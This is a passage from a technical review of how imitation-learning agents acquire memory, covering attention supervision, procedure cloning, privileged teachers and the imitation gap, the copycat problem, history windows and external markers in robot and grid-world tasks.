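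Annealing the extra supervision reduced the copying error during the weighing, but with a six-step wait, only 4 of 8 students passed the memory test, and closed-loop success remained between 8 and 13 per cent. In this task, the added objective seems to have competed with imitation for the small network's capacity.

### Marking what to remember

A teacher could also say which past observation matters. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) add marks $(p, q)$ to the recordings. Each mark means that the action at step $q$ depends on the observation at step $p$. In a T-maze, one mark would link the action at the junction to the first observation.

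Their students are transformers, which receive the whole history and calculate how much attention to give to each earlier step. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that step $i$ gives to step $j$, and let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if a mark links them and 0 otherwise. Their method, AttentionTuner, adds the loss

$$L_{\text{memory}} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[E_{ij}\log A_{ij} + (1-E_{ij})\log(1-A_{ij})\Big]$$

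to the imitation loss, with a weight of 10. It applies the added loss to just one of the network's attention calculations, so the others remain free to find links that nobody marked.

The marks raised average success sharply on three of six memory tasks, from 21 to 99.8 per cent on Mortar Mayhem, from 53 to 99.9 per cent on Hallway and from 59 to 99.9 per cent on Ordering. The low averages for plain imitation combine some nearly perfect runs with others close to zero. The training loss often stayed flat for long periods before it dropped. On Mortar Mayhem, only one plain run got past both flat stretches, and it did so about 400 passes through the data later than the runs with marks.

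These plateaus also help explain why recurrent students struggle. A transformer doesn't have to carry the cue from step to step, and attention gives the gradient a direct path from the action to the old observation. Yet transformers still often failed to learn the connection. So the gradient fading over many steps can't be the only obstacle, since a network also has to discover which of many past observations to use and how to use it.

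Yue and colleagues argue that ordinary recordings of observations and actions aren't enough for such tasks because they leave out how the teacher uses its memory. Their own results show that plain imitation was unreliable, but not that it was insufficient in general. Without any marks, their plain transformer succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time on Mystery Path, and some of its runs nearly solved Mortar Mayhem, Hallway and Ordering.

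Marks don't always help, either. In Searing Spotlights, the relevant history is all of the agent's previous actions, so the marks single out nothing. Success rose only from 62 to 64 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In Counting, both methods succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time.

Someone has to mark the recordings, although a program did so in these experiments. On Mortar Mayhem and Hallway, marking 10 per cent of the recordings worked about as well as marking all of them. Li and colleagues' future-behaviour supervision, introduced two years later, needs no marks, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same student and task.

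An older method supplies even more detail about how the teacher reached its decision. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, from 2022, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues train a student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate calculations $x_0, \dots, x_L$ before its action $a$. Given the state $s$, the loss for one decision is

$$-\log p(a \mid x, s) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s) - \log p(x_0 \mid s).$$

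In their maze task, the teacher searches outwards from its position until it finds the goal, then traces the route back to choose its next move. The student has to predict each stage of this search. The student chose correctly every time on mazes with new layouts, while ordinary behavioural cloning failed completely. In a robot task with camera images, the gain was smaller. The student scored 83.9 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier method.

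The student in Yang and colleagues' study sees the full state, so it doesn't need to remember earlier observations. Its intermediate results are more like notes made while working out a single decision. The study shows that correct actions alone can fail to teach a student the procedure behind them, even when the student sees all the information it needs. It doesn't show that copying intermediate results would help a student remember a cue during a delay.

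### Taking the demonstrator away

All these methods add a training target. Another option is to change what the agent sees so that acting well requires memory more often. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). Their agents learned to copy another player within an episode, but they learned this from rewards, so the experiment doesn't test behavioural cloning.

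In the simulated 3D world, an agent earns a point for each coloured sphere it visits in the right order and loses one for each mistake. The order changes each episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. The agent can follow a scripted bot that knows the order.

If the bot is always there, the agent has no need to remember the order. During training, Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore made the bot disappear and reappear at random within episodes. They measured the result by comparing the agent's score when the bot stayed throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), left halfway ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appeared ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the bot's own score $E$:

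$$\text{CT} = \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

An agent that only follows the bot does as well as the bot while the bot is present and earns nothing after it leaves, so it scores $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(\tfrac12) = 0.75$. An agent that also remembers the order scores close to 1.

In a simple world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot, and the measure rose to 0.75. It then learned to continue after the bot had left, and the measure approached 1. Finally, it learned to find the order by trial and error, so it no longer needed the bot. The measure fell back towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise. In separate tests with five spheres, agents that trained with the bot always present had lower values of the measure, both during training and on new tasks.

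Removing the bot was not enough by itself. The agent scored nothing when the researchers replaced its recurrent network with a feedforward one of equal size, and again when they removed an extra objective that trained it to predict the bot's position. The team's earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), concludes that reward from the environment alone is enough to learn this behaviour, given suitable variety in training and a bias towards attending to the bot. But that bias comes from the extra objective, so reward was not the only training signal.

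In Li and colleagues' leak experiment, many students that could read the slot from the object's height never learned to remember it for the whole delay. This suggests that the availability of the cue matters in imitation too.

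## What does the student learn when it and the teacher rely on different information?

A privileged teacher sees information that is missing from the student's observations. Robotics researchers often use one because a controller learns more easily in simulation if it can read an object's position or friction directly from the simulator. A student then learns to copy the controller using only the sensors that a real robot would have. The theory of memory requirements does not cover this case because it assumes that the history determines the teacher's behaviour. But the student can need a lot of memory even if the privileged teacher needs none.

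### Counting clues that the teacher never needed

Suppose one of two doors is the right one, and each is equally likely. The teacher can see which door is right and always walks through it. The student sees a series of clues instead. Each clue points to the right door with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and then disappears.

A clue for the left door multiplies the odds on left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a clue for the right door divides them by 4. If the student has seen $d$ more clues for left than for right, then

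$$P(\text{teacher goes left} \mid \text{clues}) = \frac{4^d}{1+4^d}.$$

The probability is 0.80 after one clue, 0.94 after two that agree and 0.98 after three that agree. If one of three clues disagrees with the other two, the probability is 0.80.

The logarithmic loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these, so training on the teacher's choices alone favors keeping a running count. No recording contains the count, and the teacher never kept one. Three clues can come in eight sequences, but the student needs only $d$, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3. These four values are almost equally likely, so the student has to store 2.0 bits once the clues are gone, compared with zero for the teacher.

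As the student improves, it has less to gain from learning to count the clues. Its loss at the choice is 1 bit if it ignores the clues, 0.72 bits if it remembers one, and 0.41 bits if it counts all three. Training could therefore stop at a student that remembers one clue, which already has nearly half of the possible gain.

After each history, the student's best prediction is the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations consistent with that history. Because the history determines this average, we can ask how much memory the student needs to reproduce it, just as we can when the teacher relies on the same information as the student.

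However, a student that reproduces the teacher's average finds the door less often than it could. After three clues, it would match the average exactly by choosing at random according to its own probabilities, but it would be right only 83 per cent of the time. If it always took the more probable door, it would be right 90 per cent of the time.

### Privileged teachers for robots

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method for legged robots by Kumar and colleagues, also makes a student infer hidden facts from its history. As *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an adaptation module turns a long history into a compact vector, and a base policy chooses movements from that vector and the recent state.

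However, RMA trains the module to reproduce a vector that another network computes from the simulator's true values, such as friction and load, rather than to copy actions. That vector specifies at every step what the module should infer from the past, so RMA's success doesn't show that copying actions would have been enough.

The students in *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come closer to plain imitation. They are diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into a short sequence of movements by removing noise in several steps. The training loss is the squared error in the movements. On five memory tasks from the MIKASA-Robo benchmark, the teacher was a reinforcement-learning agent that worked from the simulator's state, while the students worked from camera images. In three of the tasks, the student had to remember a colour. With 250 recordings per task, the students'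 average success rate was 26.6 per cent higher than that of MemoryVLA, an earlier robot model with a memory.

The students stored their past images and movements, so they had to learn which old information to look up, but not how to carry it forward in a hidden state. The teacher's noisy movements also limited the results. Gao and colleagues expect that more recordings, or recordings from a scripted or human teacher, would raise success on the colour tasks.

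Other tasks use teachers that are deliberately written not to use all their information. In one, a robot has six attempts to push a cube into a target area without being given the friction. The scripted teacher is given the friction and could push at the right speed immediately. Instead, it starts in the middle of the range of speeds and halves the remaining range after each push, reaching the right speed within four attempts. A student can copy this search because it observes whether each push went too far or fell short.

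A similar task with a real robot shows what happens without memory. The robot throws an object so that it slides to a stop between two lines. The right speed is 1.4 metres per second on one surface and 2.2 on the other, and the student can't tell by looking which surface it is throwing on. The teacher always tries 1.8 first and then switches to the right speed for two more throws. A student without history threw at 1.8 every time and failed in 95 per cent of episodes.

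Gao and colleagues explain that the middle speed keeps the training error lowest. That speed is the average of the two right speeds, but it is also the teacher's first throw in every recording, and a student without history has no record of which attempt it is on. The student may therefore be averaging the two speeds or repeating the first throw every time.

### When the student never sees the answer

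Memory doesn't help the student if its history never reveals what the teacher knows. Suppose the student at the two doors receives no clues, but could walk round a corner and read a sign that names the right door. The teacher already knows the right door, so in every recording it goes straight there without reading the sign. The student learns to go straight to a door too, choosing each one half the time. Reading the sign would let the student succeed every time, but the loss penalises it for giving any probability to an action the teacher never takes. More recordings wouldn't help, because the teacher doesn't read the sign in those either.

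Weihs and colleagues called the resulting shortfall the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2021), and Walsman and colleagues called such teachers "impossibly good experts" in the title of a 2023 paper. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that the gap cannot be closed when the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, because a student that relies only on that observation cannot match the teacher in both.

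The gap was measured in several simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to find a target in one of the four corners. The teacher sees which corner holds the target, while the student sees only its own position and last move.

The quickest route to any corner is four diagonal moves. The student can't predict the first move, so its loss there is 2 bits. After that, its position shows which corner the teacher is heading for, and it can predict the rest. In closed loop, such a student should pick a corner at random and walk to it. If the target isn't there, the student has no examples of what to do next, because the teacher's episodes end at the first corner. The expected success rate is therefore 25 per cent, and behavioural cloning achieved 24 per cent. Visiting all four corners takes only 28 moves, so a student that searched them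 in turn would easily have found the target.

In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a field of obstacles. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it and can turn to look elsewhere. The teacher has no reason to turn, so the student doesn't learn from its recordings to look before moving. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where five boxes are in a room, while the student has a camera with a limited view.

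| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rewards, without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

DAgger lets the student act and asks the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. This helps with situations missing from the original recordings, which may be why it worked well in CollectHealth. It does little in the other two tasks, where the teacher's answers still depend on things the student can't see. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's information, the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher in every task. The failures were therefore caused mainly by the missing information rather than the training method.

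### Training a teacher that students can copy

The last two imitation methods in the table change the teacher. SITT trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for actions that the student cannot easily match. This narrowed the gap, but the teacher's success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 93 and 95 per cent.

RAIL instead hides the private information from the teacher while it learns. It repeats three steps:

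1. Let the teacher act, and record both what it sees and what the student would see at the same moment.
2. Train two encoders, one for each view, to give matching representations to views of the same moment and different representations to views of different moments.
3. Train the teacher with rewards to act on its encoded view, without changing the encoders.

At the end, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder. For a batch of $N$ moments, let $u_i$ be the encoded teacher view and $v_i$ the encoded student view of moment $i$. The main loss in the second step is

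$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

together with the same expression in the other direction. The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. This is the loss for picking the matching student view out of $N$ candidates. Knowing the target corner doesn't help with that, because no student view contains it, so the encoders have no reason to keep it. Two further terms pull matching pairs closer together and stop the encoders from changing the policy's behaviour abruptly.

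A probe supported this account. From the encoded view at the start of Corners, it identified the target 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It always identified the agent's position, which both the teacher and the student see. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward training in the third step change the encoders, the private information apparently came back. The teacher still succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time, but the student's success rate fell to 28, 18 and 71 per cent on the three tasks.

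*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, presented an earlier version of the method in which the teacher and student had entirely separate encoders. In the later tests, sharing part of the encoder between them raised the student's success on TunnelVision from 60 to 100 per cent.

RAIL's results show that a teacher can learn to search in a way that a student can follow, but they aren't evidence of internal memory. A student can tour the four corners clockwise without memory, because its observation includes its position and last move. The method may even discourage memory. Its encoders compare what the teacher and student see at the same moment, so a cue that the student saw earlier counts as private to the teacher once the student can no longer see it. In a T-maze, the teacher would then lose access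 to the cue while in the corridor and have to guess which way to turn at the junction. An encoder that took in the student's whole history would avoid this.

### Repeating the teacher's last action

A student can also rely on information that the teacher ignored. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A student that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the teacher's recorded actions well, because the light is on while the teacher is braking. It fails when the student drives, because the light doesn't come on until the student brakes.

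Access to the past causes the same problem even without a dashboard light. Two consecutive camera frames show whether the car is moving, which reveals the driver's last action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A student that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the driver sets off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the teacher's actions rarely change and the last action is easy to recover from the history.

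Copying the last action removes most of the training loss, which explains why training would produce a student that only copies. Suppose that braking and driving are equally common overall, and that the teacher repeats its last action 99 times in 100. A student that guesses at random has a loss of 1 bit per step. Predicting a repeat with 99% probability lowers the loss to 0.08 bits, so learning to read the traffic light can reduce it by at most another 0.08 bits. If the student only copies and always takes its most probable action, it will never leave the first red light. If it samples its actions from the predicted probabilities instead, it will set off after 100 steps on average, whatever the colour of the light.

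Results from driving in a realistic video game fit this pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained students with and without the car's past positions. The students with this history predicted held-out recordings better (0.834 versus 0.989, where lower is better), but they needed more interventions on average (2.9 versus 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). The results varied widely between drives, especially for collisions.

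Wen and colleagues looked for the shortcut more directly. They trained students on two consecutive observations in six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The students' actions were more predictable than the teacher's in all six tasks, whereas merely imitating the teacher's rhythm should have made them equally predictable. The squared error in predicting the students' actions was about a third of that for the teacher's with a running cheetah figure, and about a fortieth with a humanoid. Students earned less reward in the tasks where this difference was greater, and some cheetahs never started moving.

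A recurrent student that repeats its last action meets all three conditions for internal memory. The last action is in the past, the current observation may not show it, and changing the stored action would change the next one. Copying a teacher can therefore give the student a memory that makes it perform worse.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Past actions can also mislead a student whose teacher has privileged information. In the recordings, the teacher knew the answer when it chose each action, so its earlier actions are good evidence about the answer. In closed loop, the earlier actions are the student's own, and they are less reliable evidence because some are guesses.

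Suppose the two doors are at the end of a hall, and the agent moves towards one of them at each step. The teacher moves towards the correct door 99 per cent of the time. A student with no clues about which door is correct guesses and moves left. When the first step in a recording was to the left, the odds were 99 to 1 that the left door was correct, so the student now favours left by 99 to 1.

Each clue for the right door divides the student's 99-to-1 odds for left by only 4. After three such clues, the student still favours left by about 1.5 to 1, although the clues alone would give odds of 64 to 1 for right. If the student takes another step left after each clue, it may never turn round. If the teacher's occasional errors are independent from step to step, each step left counts as another 99-to-1 piece of evidence for left, so the student becomes more confident in left even as the clues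 for right accumulate.

Ortega and colleagues describe this error in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) as a kind of delusion. They solve it by treating an agent's own actions as interventions, which change the world but aren't evidence about what the agent didn't know when it acted. The student should still learn from the results of its actions. For example, if it opens a door and finds nothing, it should learn from what it found but not from its own decision to open the door.

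*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy et al., 2022) considers tasks in which the history eventually reveals what the teacher knew. A student trained only on recordings treats its early mistakes as if the teacher had made them, and often sticks with its first choice. A student that acts for itself during training can learn to recover, because its training histories include its own mistakes.

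In the throwing robot example, what the student learns depends on how the teacher demonstrates the task. The teacher always starts with a throw at 1.8 metres per second, whatever the surface, so the student has to use where the object stopped to predict the next throw. If the teacher had used the right speed from the start, every recording would have contained three throws at the same speed, and a student could have predicted the second and third perfectly by repeating the first. If that student happened to start with 1.4 metres per second on the surface that needs 2.2, it might then have thrown at 1.4 again, even after seeing the object stop in the wrong place.

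Removing past actions from the student's input wouldn't always solve the problem. In the hall, the student's position already shows which way it has been walking.

### Keeping the useful part of the past

Without history, a student can't learn to repeat its previous action, but it also can't remember a cue. Wen and colleagues try to remove only the harmful part of the history. An encoder summarises the recent observations as a vector $e_t$, from which the student chooses its action. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, while the encoder learns to make this prediction difficult.

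If the adversary saw only $e_t$, the encoder would have to hide everything about the previous action, including what it has in common with the correct next action. Wen and colleagues therefore also show the adversary the next action, $a_t$. The encoder then tries to maximise

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

so it gains nothing by hiding information that $a_t$ already reveals. They report significant improvements across their tasks. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to act with any subset of its input features hidden, and then find the right subset by asking the teacher about selected situations or by trying different subsets in the environment. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so the search has to be selective.

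Newer students' actions can instead be too unpredictable. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test using only one previous action. Students trained to output a single best movement were again too predictable, but the actions of diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the teacher's.

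Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. Their measure, how predictable the generated movements are, can't establish this by itself, because random variation would also make the movements harder to predict. Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the student output its past movements along with its future ones. When the target included 16 past steps, predictability rose to about the teacher's level.

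They also tested the method on four tasks with real robots, including one where the robot has to stop after two scoops and one where it has to replace an old roll of tape with a new one. Students without history succeeded 15 per cent of the time on average, and failed by miscounting scoops or replacing the wrong object. Students with history but no past prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks, mostly through bad grasps and inaccurate placement. Those with both succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

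Past-token prediction rewards a student for remembering what the teacher did, which helps if those actions contain the information the student needs. For example, a robot that reached left to pick up a block can use that movement to work out where the block came from. The method should help much less in a T-maze, where the teacher's past moves are all forward and carry no information about the cue. Li and colleagues' future-behaviour supervision would reward the student for remembering the cue in the T-maze, because the cue determines the upcoming turn.

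Agarwal and colleagues question how much of the improvement came from predicting past actions. Torne and colleagues had first trained the part of the network that processes images, the image encoder, with a short history. They then kept it fixed while they trained the rest with a long history, which they presented as a way to save computing time. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, the fixed encoder contributed to success, either alone or together with past prediction, except on one task. Their own basic students all predicted past actions, and some still did badly with long histories.

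They also find that simply giving a student more history works better than earlier studies suggest. In one task, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away and then pushes the block back to the side it came from. In another, it moves a brick in the same way, but by grasping it. Long histories worked well with 12 recordings of the grasping task, but the pushing task needed 48. With only 24, students with long histories often failed to push the block properly.

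Agarwal and colleagues separated memory from skill by counting how often a student returned the block to either side, and how often it then chose the correct one. Students with long histories usually chose correctly when they completed the movements, even with few recordings, so most of their failures came from poor control rather than forgetting. This evidence is limited because each figure comes from one training run and the researchers report the best of several saved versions of each network.

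The architecture also mattered. The best design kept each past frame separate and let the network attend to the relevant ones. The transformer that Torne and colleagues used did badly on several tasks, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. This may explain some of the disagreement about long histories.

For small sets of recordings, Agarwal and colleagues vary the length of the history during training. One version starts with short histories and gradually adds longer ones, so the student can learn the movements from recent frames before it learns to use older ones. With the smallest sets, success was 1.25 to 2 times as high as with the best fixed long history.

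A lower loss again did not mean a higher success rate. When the task was to place a square nut on a peg, students given longer histories had a lower loss on both training and held-out recordings, but they succeeded less often when they controlled the robot. This comparison used a less effective architecture and a single training run for each history length.

Gao and colleagues let the student use its history only when it needs to. Their gate is a small network that looks at the current image and the robot's position and outputs 0 or 1. At 0, the student ignores its store of past images and movements. They train the gate in four stages:

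1. Train one student with history and another without it.
2. Compare their errors on recordings that neither has seen.
3. Mark the steps where the error without history is more than ten times the error with it, and train the gate to recognise them.
4. Fix the gate and train a new student on all the recordings.

The second stage estimates how much the past helps predict the current action, which is the difference between $H(A_t \mid O_t)$ and $H(A_t \mid O_t, H_t)$. It has to use recordings that are not in the training set, because extra history nearly always lowers the training error. When Gao and colleagues trained the gate together with the student, the gate tended to stay open all the time. Adding a penalty for opening made it close even when the task required memory.

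In one task, a robot lifts a cube from a coloured bin, waits two seconds while the bins change colour, and puts the cube into the bin that now has the original colour. Students with no history got stuck during the wait because they couldn't tell how long they had waited. Students with 16 steps of history moved on but chose a bin at random. With 120 steps, even an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded every time, so this task needed a long enough history but not a gate. In the policy that had a gate, it was closed 73 per cent of the time.

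The gate and the other changes helped more on harder tasks. On Gao and colleagues' own memory tasks, the gated student's average success rate was 30.1 per cent higher than that of other students with long histories. On three standard tasks that need no memory, long histories made most students worse, including those with past-token prediction, but the gated student stayed competitive. For that comparison, Gao and colleagues gave past-token prediction 120 steps of history, over seven times as many as Torne and colleagues had used.

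The gate controls only when the student reads from the past. The store normally keeps every recent movement and every eighth image, whether or not the gate is open, so the student doesn't have to predict what it will need. In a longer version of the coloured-bin task, students trained on 500 recordings succeeded 99 per cent of the time after waits of up to ten minutes, with 6,000 past images in the store. A recurrent student couldn't use the same rule to choose what to remember, because it has to retain the colour during the wait, when no action depends on it.

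## Can a student without recurrent connections have memory?

Gao and colleagues' students didn't have to remember a colour during the wait, because the system stored their past images. A feedforward student that receives only the current observation has no such store, and no method of training can give it internal memory. Its weights stay the same throughout an episode, so its action probabilities depend only on what it observes now. If the junction of a T-maze looks the same after a left cue and a right cue, its action probabilities there are the same too.

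If the student's weights kept changing during the episode, they could store the cue. But they would then carry state from one step to the next, which would make the student effectively recurrent.

### The teacher's average action

Take all the recorded steps with the same observation $o$, and let $p(a \mid o)$ be the proportion of them on which the teacher takes action $a$. A feedforward student's average loss on these steps is

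$$H(A \mid O=o) + \sum_a p(a \mid o)\log_2\frac{p(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the student. The second is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's proportions and positive otherwise. The best imitation is therefore the teacher's average behaviour over all the histories that lead to that observation. If 70 per cent of the recorded episodes have a left cue, the student should give left a probability of 0.7 at every junction. A larger network or more recordings can bring the student closer to this average but can't improve on it.

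If the loss is the squared error in a movement, the best prediction is the average movement, which the teacher may never make. If two slots are equally common, a robot without memory would move its arm towards a point halfway between them.

Li and colleagues derive how much information about the past a student needs for a given error rate. Suppose $n$ equally likely situations look the same, and the teacher takes a different action in each. To choose wrongly no more than a fraction $D$ of the time, where $D$ is at most $1 - 1/n$, a student needs at least

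$$\log_2 n - h(D) - D\log_2(n-1) \text{ bits},$$

where $h(D)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $D$. For a T-maze, $n$ is 2. An error rate of one half takes 0 bits, 10 per cent takes 0.53 bits and 1 per cent takes 0.92 bits. A student that turns correctly nine times in ten must therefore get at least half a bit about the cue from somewhere, whether that is a hidden state, a list of old observations or a chalk mark on the floor.

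### A window of past observations

The simplest remedy is to give the network its last $k$ observations as input. The network still computes each action from its current input alone, but that input now includes earlier observations.

A window works only if it reaches back to the cue, so with a delay of $n$ steps it has to contain $n+1$ observations. A student with a window of ten can solve a T-maze with a delay of nine steps, but with a delay of ten the cue has dropped out. If the last ten observations are the same after either cue, so are the student's probabilities, just as with single observations. Training on longer corridors doesn't change that. This limit is why Gao and colleagues' students with only 16 steps of history had to guess which coloured bin to use.

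A window can also be wasteful. The T-maze requires one bit of memory in a corridor of any length, but the window has to grow with the corridor and fill up with identical pictures of its walls. Li and colleagues measured this cost for their transformer, which looks back over the whole episode:

| Steps of history | Transformer: storage | Transformer: time per action | Student with a discrete code: storage | Student with a discrete code: time per action |
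|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.2 kB | 1.1 ms | 129 bytes | 0.54 ms |
| 1,024 | 262 kB | 29 ms | 129 bytes | 0.55 ms |

The transformer slowed down because it reprocessed its entire history at every step. Saving the intermediate results would avoid most of that work, but the storage would still grow.

Whether a window counts as internal memory depends on whether the stored observations are considered part of the agent. If they are, they can meet all three conditions. But the designer, not training, set the window to keep the last ten observations and discard the rest. The student learned only which of those ten to use.

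A recurrent student has to learn to store the cue, keep it and read it later, whereas a student that is given a window of recent history only has to learn to read it. If the student with the window succeeds, that is evidence that matching actions can teach a network to use a record of the past, but not that it can teach a network to make one. The same is true of transformers that receive the full history.

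### Leaving marks in the world

An agent can also store information outside itself, as a person does by leaving a book next to the door. In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*, Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues compared this kind of storage with recurrent connections and with delay lines, which supply past observations as an input window does.

In their task, an agent at the bottom has to catch two balls that fall at different speeds, one on each side. It has two trials, one with the fast ball on the left and one with it on the right, and succeeds only if it catches all four balls. The agent has five range sensors and doesn't sense its own position. Both balls start in range, but the slow one is out of range by the time the agent has caught the fast one. An agent that responds only to its current sensor readings would then move in the same direction in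 both trials, so it would head toward the slow ball in only one of them.

The marker agents were feedforward, but they could drop markers and detect them with two extra sensors. Mahato and colleagues evolved each kind of agent 150 times, with 200 agents per generation and at most 100 generations. Evolution changed both the weights and the connections.

| Type of agent | Runs that succeeded | Average generation of first success |
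|---|---|---|
| Markers | 100% | 11 |
| 5 sets of delayed inputs | 61% | 48 |
| 10 sets | 75% | 50 |
| 15 sets | 73% | 53 |
| 20 sets | 77% | 47 |
| Recurrent connections | 36% | 59 |

Many marker agents dropped only a few markers while chasing the fast ball in one arrangement, but kept dropping them until they caught it in the other. They could therefore use what they detected afterwards to choose which way to go. When Mahato and colleagues changed the speed of the balls, the marker agents still succeeded at lower speeds and some higher ones, while most of the other agents became much less successful. Delay lines are probably sensitive to speed because they supply input from a fixed number of steps earlier, and that input is different when the balls fall faster.

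The comparison favours markers because the marker agents started with their marker sensors and marker output already connected, whereas evolution had to add recurrent connections to networks that started without any. The 36 per cent therefore does not measure how well recurrent networks can remember. In preliminary runs that allowed both markers and recurrent connections, the successful networks that the researchers show had at most one recurrent loop. The researchers expect markers to work for spatial tasks but perhaps not for remembering sequences.

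The marks can be bits in an external memory instead of physical objects. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms on agents whose actions could set and clear such bits. In one task, a cart travels along five locations to pick up a load and bring it back, but it can't observe whether it is loaded. Halfway along, the cart gets the same observation in both directions, but it should move right if it is empty and left if it is loaded.

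The cart can solve the problem with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It goes right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. The agent was only a table with a value for each action after each observation, and the observation included the bit. Over 50 runs, both algorithms usually found the shortest trip, although some runs later lost it.

Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point, where picking up a load led to a punishment. The VAPS algorithm consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. The researchers attribute this to SARSA punishing every choice in the chain for a single wrong pick-up. An external bit makes memory possible, but, as with a hidden state, the agent must still learn when to write to it and how to use what is stored.

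They call the bit external, but they also describe it as one of the agent's two components. It works much like a hidden state with two values, except that writing to it is an action, so a recording of the agent's actions would include every write.

In a third study, the environment records information about the past. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about what comes next.

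They also used rewards to train agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, using only the current observation. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a simple linear agent with 16 weights per action earned more than one with 64 weights and no path. In another version, the agent left a gradually fading trail on the cells it visited. It got no reward for making or following the trail, but it earned more than an agent without one at almost every size. With 256 weights, it did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail, and the result was statistically significant.

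This is weaker evidence of memory than the ball-catching task. The route to the goal was the same in every episode, and each cell had its own faint pattern, so an agent that recognised the patterns didn't need to remember anything about the current episode. Martin and colleagues measure how many fewer weights the agent needs. In some comparisons, simple geometric landmarks also let it use fewer weights, although they contain no record of what the agent did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making locations easier to tell apart.

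### Can copying teach an agent to leave marks?

All these agents learned from rewards or evolved. Either process can favour a new way of marking the world, because an agent gets the same score for catching a ball whatever guided it there. Cloning compares every action with the teacher's, which suggests that it can favour only traces that the teacher's own behaviour leaves.

A teacher in a T-maze might remember the cue internally and never drop markers, even though it could. A student that gives "drop a marker" a probability of 0.1 where the teacher moves forward incurs a loss of at least 0.15 bits on that step. This doesn't reduce its loss at the junction, because it trains on the teacher's observations, which contain no markers. Training therefore discourages the student from dropping markers and gives it no practice in reading them.

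The outcome should be different if the teacher is one of Mahato and colleagues' marker agents. All of that agent's actions, including dropping markers, depend only on what it senses at that moment, so its memory requirement is zero bits. A feedforward student could in principle copy it exactly and catch both balls without internal memory.

A teacher can also leave an unintended trace. In the first recordings of the weighing task, the robot put objects down in places that depended on their mass. A feedforward student could have learned to read this trace from the recordings, but using it in closed loop would have been harder, because the student would have had to set the object down itself. The objects' positions varied by at most 11 millimetres, so an imitation error of about 2 centimetres, which one of Li and colleagues' students had in another task, would have hidden the trace.

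The trace also has to last until the student needs it. In the displayed-number task, the teacher's approach to the object reveals which quarter of the range the number is in, and therefore also the half that determines the placement. For three steps, the student can work out the slot from the arm's position alone. Once the arm moves on, the student again needs 1 bit of memory. A recurrent student could copy the information into its code during those three steps, but a feedforward student has no internal state in which to store it.

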